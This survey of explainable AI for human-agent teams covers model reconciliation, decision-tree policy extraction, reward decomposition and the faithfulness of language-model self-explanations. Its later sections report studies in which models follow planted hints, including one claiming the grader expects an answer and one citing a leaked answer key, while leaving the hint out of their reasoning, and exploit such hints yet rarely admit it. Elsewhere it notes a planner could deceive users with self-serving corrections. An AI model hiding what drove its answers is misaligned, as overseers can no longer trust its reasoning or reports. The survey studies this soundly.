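A short explanation may also be the wrong one to learn from. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that a plan can have several minimal explanations and that users value them differently, even when they are equivalent in theory. "Aisle 3 is blocked right now" would explain today's detour as well as the scanner rule does, but the person couldn't use it tomorrow. For co-learning, the designer could make the search favor rules over temporary facts. Chakraborti and colleagues' algorithm allows this because it can weight each correction differently.

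### When the models are missing

Many teams, however, have neither of the models that the method compares. A planner has an explicit list of what each action requires, but a learned policy may not. The person's beliefs are no easier to obtain, and Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) assumed that the program already had them, in the same format as its own. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It presents model reconciliation as important when agent and observer have different beliefs, but for its own learned agent it uses saliency maps instead, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a decision.

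The method's other assumptions cause problems even when both models exist. It assumes that the person can find the best plan as well as the planner can, but someone who has all the facts may still not see why a 30-step plan beats the alternatives. The corrections also run only from agent to person, so if the person is right about the aisle and the robot is wrong, the person will learn the robot's mistake. The formula also doesn't require the corrections to be true. Chakraborti and colleagues restricted them to statements from the agent's model, and acknowledged that without this restriction a planner could deceive people by telling them whatever made its plan look good.

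Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, found a way to do without the person's model. The agent starts with a list of messages that it could send. Earlier users watch it work after seeing various selections of these messages, and mark each step as understandable or puzzling. A decision tree then learns to predict these marks, and the agent chooses the set of messages m that minimises

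cost(m) + α × (number of steps predicted to be puzzling after m),

where α sets how much length is worth accepting to remove one puzzling step.

Their test resembles the workshop example. A warehouse robot with a full battery made a detour to an inspection station because it was carrying a fragile box. The researchers recruited 45 people online and excluded seven who had found nothing puzzling before any explanation. The decision tree, trained on the other 38, scored 0.935 in cross-validation. It predicted that the message "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" would be enough alone, because people would infer that the box was fragile. The formal method would also have told them that the box was fragile. Similarly, a person in the workshop who couldn't see the scanner's light might infer from the scanner rule and the detour that the scanner was on.

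This works only if new users resemble the earlier ones. Sreedharan and colleagues gave all their participants the same briefing and suggested grouping more varied users by type. Co-learning is harder because, after a month of work, a partner may no longer resemble the newcomers whose data trained the decision tree.

The agent can also let the person reveal the disagreement. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user asks a question such as "why not aisle 3?" and the planner turns it into a constraint that the plan must use aisle 3. It can then plan again and show what goes wrong. The agent doesn't have to guess what the person believes, but the person has to notice that something is odd and think of an alternative.

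The agent's missing model is the harder problem. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) built small pieces of one on demand, using concepts supplied by the user. Their method needs a simulator, or some other source of sample experiences, and a classifier for each concept that can tell whether it holds in a given situation. In the workshop it would go roughly like this:

1. The person asks why the robot didn't take aisle 3. The system simulates that route, and it fails.
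2. The system lists the concepts that were absent when it failed, say "scanner off", "floor dry" and "aisle 2 empty". Any of them might be a requirement.
3. It simulates other trips down aisle 3. One succeeds on a wet floor, so the system strikes out "floor dry". Another succeeds with a cart in aisle 2, which rules out "aisle 2 empty".
4. No trip succeeds with the scanner running, so "scanner off" stays on the list, and the system offers it as the reason.

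If no candidates remain on the list, the user's vocabulary lacks the concept that matters, and the system can report that. Because classifiers make mistakes, the full method assigns each candidate a probability instead of eliminating it immediately.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested these explanations with a box-pushing puzzle in which players had to turn on a switch before they could push anything. Students who broke this hidden rule saw either the missing requirement or a saliency map. The 23 who saw the requirement finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw maps, even though the maps highlighted the switch. The students had to solve the puzzle themselves, so they evidently learned something about the task. But the puzzle was small and had only one hidden rule, and the classifiers were more than 99% accurate, which would be hard to match in a real workshop.

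The method also assumes that the agent's decisions follow soundly from its model of the task. A robot trained by trial and error might have learned to avoid aisle 3 at certain hours, when the scanner is often running. "A running scanner blocks aisle 3" would be true and worth knowing, but it wouldn't be the robot's reason, and the person would mispredict the robot whenever the scanner ran outside those hours or was off during them.

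Mirsky and colleagues note that writing down task knowledge and models of partners has traditionally taken a lot of engineering. They suggest that language models could propose both, provided that someone validates the proposals. For example, a developer could ask a language model for twenty possible requirements for driving down an aisle and test them in the simulator, which is much less work than thinking of them all.

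### Showing intentions through behaviour

An agent can also reduce the need for explanations by acting differently, most simply by doing what the person expects. Researchers call a plan explicable if it is at or near the best plan in the person's model and still reaches the goal in the agent's model. In Chakraborti and colleagues' 2018 study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, while the explicable plans needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans needed one correction and had a cost of 8.5. Participants asked for fewer explanations of explicable plans, but they still asked about a third of the time, perhaps because they lost more points for wrong answers than for explanations.

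Explicable plans have another drawback for co-learning, because a robot that always does what the person expects gives them no reason to change their mind. In the workshop, the robot couldn't go down aisle 3 with the scanner running. If it could do so slowly, the person would go on believing that aisle 3 was fine and would never find out why deliveries were late.

In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished legible robot motion from predictable robot motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. The two can conflict because the most efficient path to one goal may look much like the path to another until the last moment.

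Suppose the robot approaches the point where aisles 3 and 4 divide, and the person thinks it is three times as likely to take aisle 3 as aisle 4. If it drives up the middle, as it would on either route, those odds don't change. If it swings towards aisle 4 early, and the person thinks it is nine times as likely to do that when heading for aisle 4 as when heading for aisle 3, the odds become three to one in favour of aisle 4. The early swing adds perhaps a metre to the robot's route and gives the person time to move.

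Observer-aware planning extends this to whole plans. The agent considers how people will interpret its actions when it decides what to do. This can suit fast work, where people have little time to read explanations. In one task in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, the agent decided so quickly that all the experts felt overwhelmed, and they thought they had learned more from observing it than from reading its explanations.

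A robot's movement shows where it is going much better than why. A person who relies on the robot's swing has to watch for it on every trip, and can't use the scanner's schedule to work out where to stand that afternoon.

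## Getting explanations out of a learned policy

Suppose the designer has decided that the robot should give the reason for its detours. The robot's policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with no part labelled "scanner", so the designer can't read the reason directly from it. The designer can replace the network with a policy that is interpretable by design, or keep it and add a post hoc explanation.

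For example, an engineer might train a small decision tree to copy the network, then use the tree as either the policy or a post hoc explanation. If the robot runs on the tree, whatever people read in it is true of the robot. If the robot keeps running on the network and the tree only appears on a screen, the explanation may be wrong.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, usually about one measurement at a time. The robot's tree might start with "Is the scanner running?", and a yes might lead straight to "take aisle 4". Anyone can trace a decision by answering the questions from the top, but trees are hard to train by trial and error. A neural network improves through many tiny adjustments to its numbers, because each one slightly changes its behaviour. In a tree, small changes to a threshold usually have no effect until one of them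 reverses a decision.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, got round this by training a network first and then copying it. Much later work builds on their algorithm, VIPER. In the workshop it would go like this:

1. The network drives the robot, and the program records each situation with the action that the network chose.
2. The program fits a tree to these records.
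3. The tree drives the robot. Its mistakes take it into situations that the network never got into, and the program records what the network would have done there.
4. The program adds the new records to the old ones, fits another tree and repeats. At the end it keeps the tree that performed best.

Without step 3, the tree would never learn to recover from its own errors. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, copied networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of various kinds. On control tasks and simulated robots, copies trained only on the network's runs did worse than copies also trained on their own runs.

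VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake would be costly. The weight of a situation *s* is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after action *a*, the minimum is over all actions, and V(s) is the total to expect from following the network. In an empty aisle, the robot's best and worst actions might differ by 2 points. When someone steps out in front of it they might differ by 60, so that record would count 30 times as much.

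In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and end points together) for a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967. The size depends heavily on the task. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, but controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757. Nobody can follow even 769 nodes while doing physical work, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always look up which rules in a deep tree led to an action, but can't do the computation themselves.

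A small tree may also be unable to copy the network well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that such copies perform poorly, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### Training the tree itself

Another approach is to train a blurred tree and sharpen it afterwards. In the differentiable decision trees of Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, the answer to each question is a number between 0 and 1:

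μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here *x* is the list of measurements, β holds a weight for each of them, φ is a threshold and α controls how sharply the answer moves from no to yes. Every branch contributes to the decision in proportion to these answers, so small adjustments change the decision only slightly and ordinary training works. To make the result readable, Silva and colleagues kept only the measurement with the largest weight in each question, divided the threshold by that weight and turned the answer into a plain yes or no.

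That last step can ruin the policy. Suppose the robot detects the scanner by its hum and light, and each sensor reads 1 when the scanner is on and 0 when it is off. Training produced the question "Is 0.6 × hum + 0.5 × light above 0.8?" With the scanner on, the sum is 1.1, so the robot correctly takes aisle 4. The hum has the larger weight, so the conversion drops the light and divides 0.8 by 0.6. The readable question becomes "Is the hum above 1.33?" The hum reading never exceeds 1, so the robot now turns into aisle 3 every time.

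Silva and colleagues saw losses of this kind in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Their blurred tree averaged 97.9, and the readable version averaged −88. On the easier pole-balancing task, the conversion lowered the score only from 500 to 499.5. In a small study, 15 people traced decisions by hand for five situations. They were faster with a readable tree or a list of rules than with a simplified network, and rated both easier to use. They had the tree in front of them, though, so the study doesn't show how much of it they could remember.

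Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, removed the conversion. In their method, SYMPOL, the agent always acts on a sharp tree in which each question uses one measurement. The training procedure treats the questions as smooth only when it calculates its next adjustment. People therefore read the same tree that earned the rewards. After pruning, the trees had about 50 nodes on average. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another method, DTPO, that improves a tree step by step without imitating a network.

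Marton and colleagues compared the approaches in LunarLander, where Kohler and colleagues count 200 points as solving the task:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 241 |
| Readable tree, trained directly (SYMPOL) | −57 |
| Readable tree, copied from the network (larger) | −150 |
| Readable tree, copied from the network (smaller) | −197 |
| Blurred tree | −124 |
| Readable tree, converted from the blurred one | −221 |

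Direct training produced the best readable tree, but it was still a long way from landing the spacecraft reliably.

Where a tree does work, people can find mistakes in it that good scores would hide. Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL on a small grid world in which the agent had to walk around lava to a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but the tree contained only rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and none for finding the goal. As they expected from the tree, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. When they retrained it with random positions, the new tree did include the goal. A person working with the first version would have misunderstood what it had learned to do, and watching it in the original room would not have corrected that.

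Changing a question near the top of a tree can send many situations down a different path, which is a drawback for co-learning. Marton and colleagues treat this as a training problem and reduce it by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. It is also a problem for a partner who has learned the tree, because one night of further training might make half of what they know outdated.

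### A manager with twelve subtasks

A policy can also be readable at one level and opaque below it. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) presents such an agent for Overcooked, called Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents (HA²). A manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion from the dispenser, placing an onion in the pot or serving soup. A worker then chooses the individual moves. One of the twelve subtasks is "unknown", which doesn't explain what the agent is doing.

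They first trained the worker on one subtask at a time, with a reward of +1 for completing the right subtask and −1 otherwise. They then trained the manager with the game's usual 20 points per soup, after ruling out subtasks that were impossible at that moment, such as putting down an onion the cook wasn't holding. Training the two separately should prevent some odd habits, such as putting an onion in the pot only when the training partner stands on a certain tile and faces a certain way. An agent that controls every move might learn this habit, but the manager doesn't control the moves and the worker earns nothing from what the partner does, so neither is likely to learn it.

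When paired with people, HA² scored significantly higher than agents that had trained with the same partners but had no manager. In two studies, with 47 and 24 participants, people preferred HA² in 58% and 65% of comparisons and rated it as more understandable. Participants did not see the subtasks, so they must have been judging its behaviour. After the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen, the two versions of HA² averaged 112 and 127 points when paired with copies of themselves, while the ordinary agents scored about 10.

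Even if a display showed the current subtask, a message such as "picking up a dish" wouldn't explain why the agent chose a dish over an onion. The manager's neural network makes that choice, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the agent is still opaque. They also warn that the agent could lead people to trust it too much.

The agent may also drop the subtask a moment later. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, point out that the manager chooses a subtask again at every time step, based only on the current situation, and keeps no record of why it switched or what else it considered. Suppose it has a 5% chance of switching at each step. At five steps per second, the chance that it keeps the same subtask for three seconds is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The message would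 be true when it appeared but more likely than not out of date three seconds later. A participant in their user study complained that the agent announced one thing and did another.

A designer could fix part of this with two changes, though neither would explain why the manager chose a subtask. The manager assigns a probability to every subtask, so the display could also show the second most likely one, and the person could see from a near tie that the agent might switch. The designer could also make the manager keep each subtask for a minimum time, but that might make the agent play worse. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the manager choose again at every step because the agent learned faster that way and performed better with the computing time they had.

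### Explaining a policy that stays opaque

Many strong partners have no level that a person can read. For example, the Overcooked agent that Sheng and Paleja presented in 2026 chooses its moves partly from a learned summary of recent play, stored as a list of unlabeled numbers. An agent like that needs a separate explanation method, and the available methods explain different things.

**Reward decomposition** shows which considerations favoured one action over another. Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2019. Normally an agent estimates a single total for each action. With decomposition it keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward and adds them up to choose:

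Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the scanner is off, the repairs in aisle 5 are finished, and a pallet is blocking aisle 4. The robot has to choose between aisles 3 and 5, and people often step out into aisle 3.

| | Time | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 3 | −20 | −15 | −35 |
| Aisle 5 | −30 | −1 | −31 |
| Advantage of aisle 5 | −10 | +14 | +4 |

Aisle 5 scores 4 points higher than aisle 3, although it is slower. To keep the explanation short, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the 14-point advantage in collision risk is enough to outweigh the 10 points of disadvantages, so the robot can report "aisle 5, because of collision risk". The numbers also show how close the decision was. If the collision estimate for aisle 3 improved from −15 to −10, aisle 3 would score a point higher than aisle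 5. Someone who knows that the people in aisle 3 have moved to another building can therefore see that the robot's estimate is out of date and that correcting it would change the route.

The method can only use the categories that the designer set up. If the training reward combines collisions with people and scrapes against shelves into one total, no later calculation on that total will separate them. The method also works best when the agent chooses by adding up the estimates. An engineer can calculate the estimates afterwards for a network that chooses in some other way, but then they describe the likely results of the choice and may have played no part in making it.

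Decomposition alone may not be enough for ordinary users. In 2019, Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested it with 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each group saw bars for each type of expected reward, saliency maps, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both had a significantly better mental model of the agent than the group that saw neither.

**Policy summaries** show what the agent does when it matters most. A new partner can't watch weeks of recordings, and most of them would show a robot driving down an empty aisle. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, picks out the situations with the largest difference between the best and the worst action,

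I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

and shows a short clip of each. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q, this is exactly the weight VIPER uses. The situations in which a copy most needs to be right are also the ones that a person most needs to see.

Aisles 3 and 5 differ by only 4 points, so HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave that choice out. A clip of the robot braking for someone would come near the top. In the original experiments, which used Pac-Man, these summaries helped people judge which of two agents was better. In 2021, Tobias Huber and colleagues found that people who saw important situations understood agents better than people who saw randomly chosen ones, and that adding saliency maps mostly made no significant difference.

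Clips of real behaviour accurately show what the agent did, but the person still has to infer the rule behind it, and five detours can fit the wrong rule as well as the right one. The selection also depends on the agent's estimates. If the robot has never learned that oil on the floor is dangerous, its estimates for an oily aisle will be nearly the same for every action, and HIGHLIGHTS will skip a situation the person ought to know about.

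**Causal and counterfactual explanations** describe why an agent took one action and why it didn't take another. Prashan Madumal and colleagues studied them in 2020 with agents that play the strategy game StarCraft II. A person first draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For instance, barracks allow the player to train soldiers, and soldiers destroy enemy buildings. The program then learns from play how strong each effect is. It explains why the agent built barracks by following the arrows from that action to the goal, and why the agent didn't build something else by comparing the two chains. In a study with 120 people, these explanations helped participants predict the agent's behaviour better than two simpler kinds did.

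The diagram describes the game, however, and the network may have learned to build barracks for some other reason, or simply because doing so at that point tended to end well. A counterfactual test examines the policy more directly. The engineer changes only one input and runs the network again. If the robot would take aisle 3 with the scanner off and aisle 4 with it on, the scanner affects its choice in that situation. Matthew Olson and colleagues (2021) applied a similar method to Atari games, generating a slightly altered screen for which the agent would have chosen another action. This made it easier for people without machine-learning training to identify a flawed agent. The smallest change that alters a decision isn't always a useful explanation, though. A robot might indeed have taken aisle 3 if the gearbox had weighed two grams less, but knowing that wouldn't help anyone.

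**Partner-prediction models** predict what the agent will do next, without giving reasons. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, treated two Overcooked agents as black boxes. They recorded each one playing with copies of itself and with other agents of varying skill, then trained a separate network to predict its next three actions from the last ten steps. During the game, arrows and icons on the kitchen floor showed the predictions.

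Eighty-seven people took part in three groups: one saw the trained predictor's predictions, one saw random predictions and one saw none. Each person played with both agents in five kitchens, which gave 860 usable games. Teams with the trained predictor scored significantly more than teams without one in four of the kitchens. The fifth had an obvious division of labour, with one player filling pots and the other serving, and their paths hardly crossed. Random predictions didn't help, so the gain didn't come from having arrows on the screen. People with the trained predictor also felt better able to tell what their partner intended.

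With human players, the model predicted between 60% and 87% of individual actions correctly. In Wang and colleagues' figures, accuracy was lower with people than with artificial partners in seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, probably because people got into situations that the recordings didn't cover. The largest drop was from 76% to 60%. The arrows still helped, which suggests that a team can benefit from a fairly rough forecast when two players have to get past each other in a corridor.

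This is the strongest evidence here that explaining an opaque agent can improve a team's results, but it is weak evidence about learning, because nobody tested whether people could predict the agent without the arrows. The agents also stayed the same throughout. If an agent kept learning, its behavior would gradually diverge from the recordings, and someone would have to retrain the predictor.

### Checking that an explanation is faithful

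The usual measure for a copied policy is agreement, the share of situations in which the copy and the original choose the same action. Agreement depends heavily on which situations are tested. Suppose the workshop's network makes 1,000 decisions in a week and a small decision tree agrees with 990 of them, or 99%. In the other ten, someone was kneeling in the aisle, and the network stopped the robot when the tree would have driven on. Anyone who relies on the tree to predict the robot will be wrong every time someone kneels in its way.

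VIPER's weights give a very different result. If an ordinary decision has a weight of 2 and each of the ten rare ones has a weight of 200, the weighted agreement is

(990 × 2) / (990 × 2 + 10 × 200) = 1,980 / 3,980 ≈ 50%.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. In one task they construct, a copy that makes the wrong choice in a single situation gets no reward, while another that makes the wrong choice almost everywhere gets nearly the full reward. Training procedures that fit a small tree to ordinary records tend to produce copies like the one in the workshop. A small tree has room for only a few questions, and getting common cases exactly right increases agreement more than using a question to check for kneeling people.

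Another check is to let the copy act and compare its scores with the original's. Marton and colleagues did this for all their readable trees and expressed the drop in units of the scores' normal spread. The drop was 2.5 to 3.4 for trees copied from a network, 3.1 for trees converted from blurred ones and close to zero for SYMPOL. A large drop shows that the copy is unfaithful somewhere, but a copy can match the original's score and still act differently in some situations. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that matched the network's perfect score over 50 games. A program that searches systematically for failures then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball, a mistake the original network didn't make.

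Because the tree would play the game itself, Bastani and colleagues could repair it by adding a question at the top, and then prove that it never lost. If the unrepaired tree had been used to explain the network instead, it would have led people to expect a miss that the network did not make. Bastani and colleagues also had no way to tell whether the network failed somewhere else. In another test, they measured how far a situation could change before the policy changed its action. This took under three seconds per situation for a tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four cases, and a fifth was unfinished after an hour. Kohler and colleagues reasonably object that such comparisons use different software for trees and networks, but their own tests also show that checking gets much slower as networks grow.

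An explanation that names a cause needs a test in which only that cause changes. Suppose a decision tree attributes a robot's choice of aisle 4 to a running scanner, but the robot goes by the time of day. If the scanner usually runs at the same times, the tree will still match the robot's choices on almost every ordinary day. A tester can check by running the policy at ten in the morning with the scanner on and again with it off. If the robot takes aisle 4 both times, the scanner isn't the reason. Asking people whether the explanation is clear or convincing can't detect this error, since "the scanner was running" sounds equally sensible whether or not it was the reason.

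### Whether readable policies perform worse

If readable policies worked as well as opaque ones, there would be little need for post hoc methods. Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, and that the loss of accuracy is often a myth. In 2022, Yishay Mansour, Michal Moshkovitz and Rudin extended the argument to agents by proving that small decision trees can solve a class of mazes optimally. Kohler and colleagues reply that the questions in those trees combine several measurements, and that nobody checked whether people could read them.

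Some of the evidence for readable policies looks weaker now than when it was published. Silva and colleagues reported that their blurred tree did at least as well as a neural network on every task, and in LunarLander it scored 97.9 against the network's 87.7. But Marton and colleagues' network later scored 241 in that game. The two set-ups differ, but 87.7 is well short of solving the task, so Silva and colleagues probably compared their tree with a poorly trained network.

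The large comparison by Kohler and colleagues found that no one kind of policy was best in every game. They rewrote each small policy as a plain sequence of Python instructions and estimated its readability from the time it took to choose an action and the length of the program. A decision tree gave the best balance of readability and score in Pong, while a very small neural network did in LunarLander. Only fairly simple policies succeeded in Pong, perhaps because simplicity kept them from overfitting to their training. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, where the input is 180 numbers. A deep tree can do well on one readability measure and badly on the other, because it checks only a few of its conditions to choose an action but takes a long time to read in full. No people took part in the study, so the results measure how short and fast the policies are and are only indirect evidence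 of whether anyone would understand them.

The pattern depends partly on the kind of decision. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) concludes that trees are best suited to tasks made up of categories, such as whether a square contains lava. In one such grid world, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the neural network 0.760. Landing a spacecraft depends on several quantities that change smoothly together, which a tree can only approximate with many small steps. The workshop robot makes both kinds of decision. A tree would suit its choice of aisle, which depends on facts such as whether the scanner is running. A network could still handle the steering, since the person rarely needs a reason for a two-degree turn. If the input were a camera image, another program would first have to turn its many thousands of numbers into such facts, and that program could be opaque too.

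These comparisons also measure only the agent's score, and a team might do better with a slightly worse agent. Suppose the network averages 60 seconds per delivery, but the person waits in the wrong place one time in five and loses 30 seconds. The team's average is then 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 66 seconds. A readable tree takes 63 seconds, but a person who has learned it goes to the wrong place only one time in twenty, so the team averages 63 + 0.05 × 30 = 64.5 seconds, even though the tree is 5% slower than the network. If each mistake lost only 10 seconds, the team would be faster with the network, averaging 62 seconds instead of 63.5.

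## Using explanations that language-model agents give of themselves

A language-model agent can write its own explanations. Suppose the workshop's owners install one to plan each day's deliveries. The person can ask why bench 2 comes last, get an answer in plain English and ask a follow-up question. The agent can also ask what the person already knows about the scanner and start its explanation from there. Model reconciliation assumed that the program already had the person's beliefs in a usable format, but the agent can learn at least some of them by talking with the person.

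However, the explanation comes from the same opaque network as the plan, and the network can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the plan. Suppose the supervisor has written "I think bench 2 can wait" at the top of the order list. The assistant puts bench 2 last and explains that aisle 4 is busy in the morning. This is true, but without the note the assistant would have put bench 2 first. The person now expects bench 2 to come last on every busy morning, and will be wrong once the note is gone. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation without telling them what it was based on.

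### Testing written reasoning with planted hints

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length, often in a separate text that users may not see. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, these steps can influence the answer, but they may still leave out something else that influenced it.

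In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the test that grew out of this work:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that answer.
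4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation may still omit what changed the answer. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

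Both models are old now. Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with it, but the kind of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint told the model | Share of cases acknowledged |
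|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The hints least often acknowledged in the models' explanations were the models' own past choices and another person's opinion. This is awkward for co-learning because a long-term partner supplies both all the time.

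The exact percentages are less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgment was broader. The scores also depend on the method used to detect acknowledgments. For Qwen3.5-27B, one automated judge found acknowledgments in 68.3% of cases, while a procedure that combined keywords with a panel of three models found them in 98.9%.

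Chance can also make a model look less faithful than it is. Suppose adding any text to a question changes 6% of a model's answers, spread evenly over the three other options. Then 2% of all answers would switch to the hinted option by accident. If the model appears to follow hints 20% of the time, a tenth of those cases would be accidental, and leaving the hint out of its reasoning in those cases would not be unfaithful, because the hint had no influence.

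Young also searched the hidden reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt had asked the models to select exactly one option, so there was little reason for the answers to mention anything else. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgments.

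A model's written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful, but that reasoning can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. By that standard, the assistant's reasoning about how to fit forty deliveries into a morning would deserve more trust than its reasoning about which of two aisles to use.

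Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasons without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between answers to linked questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is aisle 3 longer than aisle 4?" and "Is aisle 4 longer than aisle 3?", and give a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models generally did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. Developers can train models to score higher on such tests, but an improvement on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

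### Whether self-explanations help anyone predict the agent

Hint tests become less useful as models get better at ignoring hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the first model's judgment on a description that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

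(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, while perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given 77.8%.

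Between 5% and 15% of explanations were bad enough that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to its stated principle.

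Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements worked almost as well, with the score falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the others. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but most of the benefit evidently came from reading a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

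Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such privileged self-knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, then trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The two studies' tests are too different to settle the question, but both suggest that an agent's self-knowledge, if any, adds little to what an outside observer can work out. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour. These helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong.

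All these observers were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain themselves better. Still, a large rise in confidence with hardly any rise in accuracy is bad for someone who has to decide when to rely on an agent.

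The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the next question, and did harm when they offered a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read that being a mail carrier was less dangerous than some other jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

### Agents that try to teach people about themselves

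So far the agent has only answered questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that it take the initiative. Over a conversation of several turns, the agent would work out what the user knows and misunderstands, and use this to help the user understand the agent better. The workshop's assistant might ask the person to guess tomorrow's first delivery, find that they expect bench 2, and explain what they have missed.

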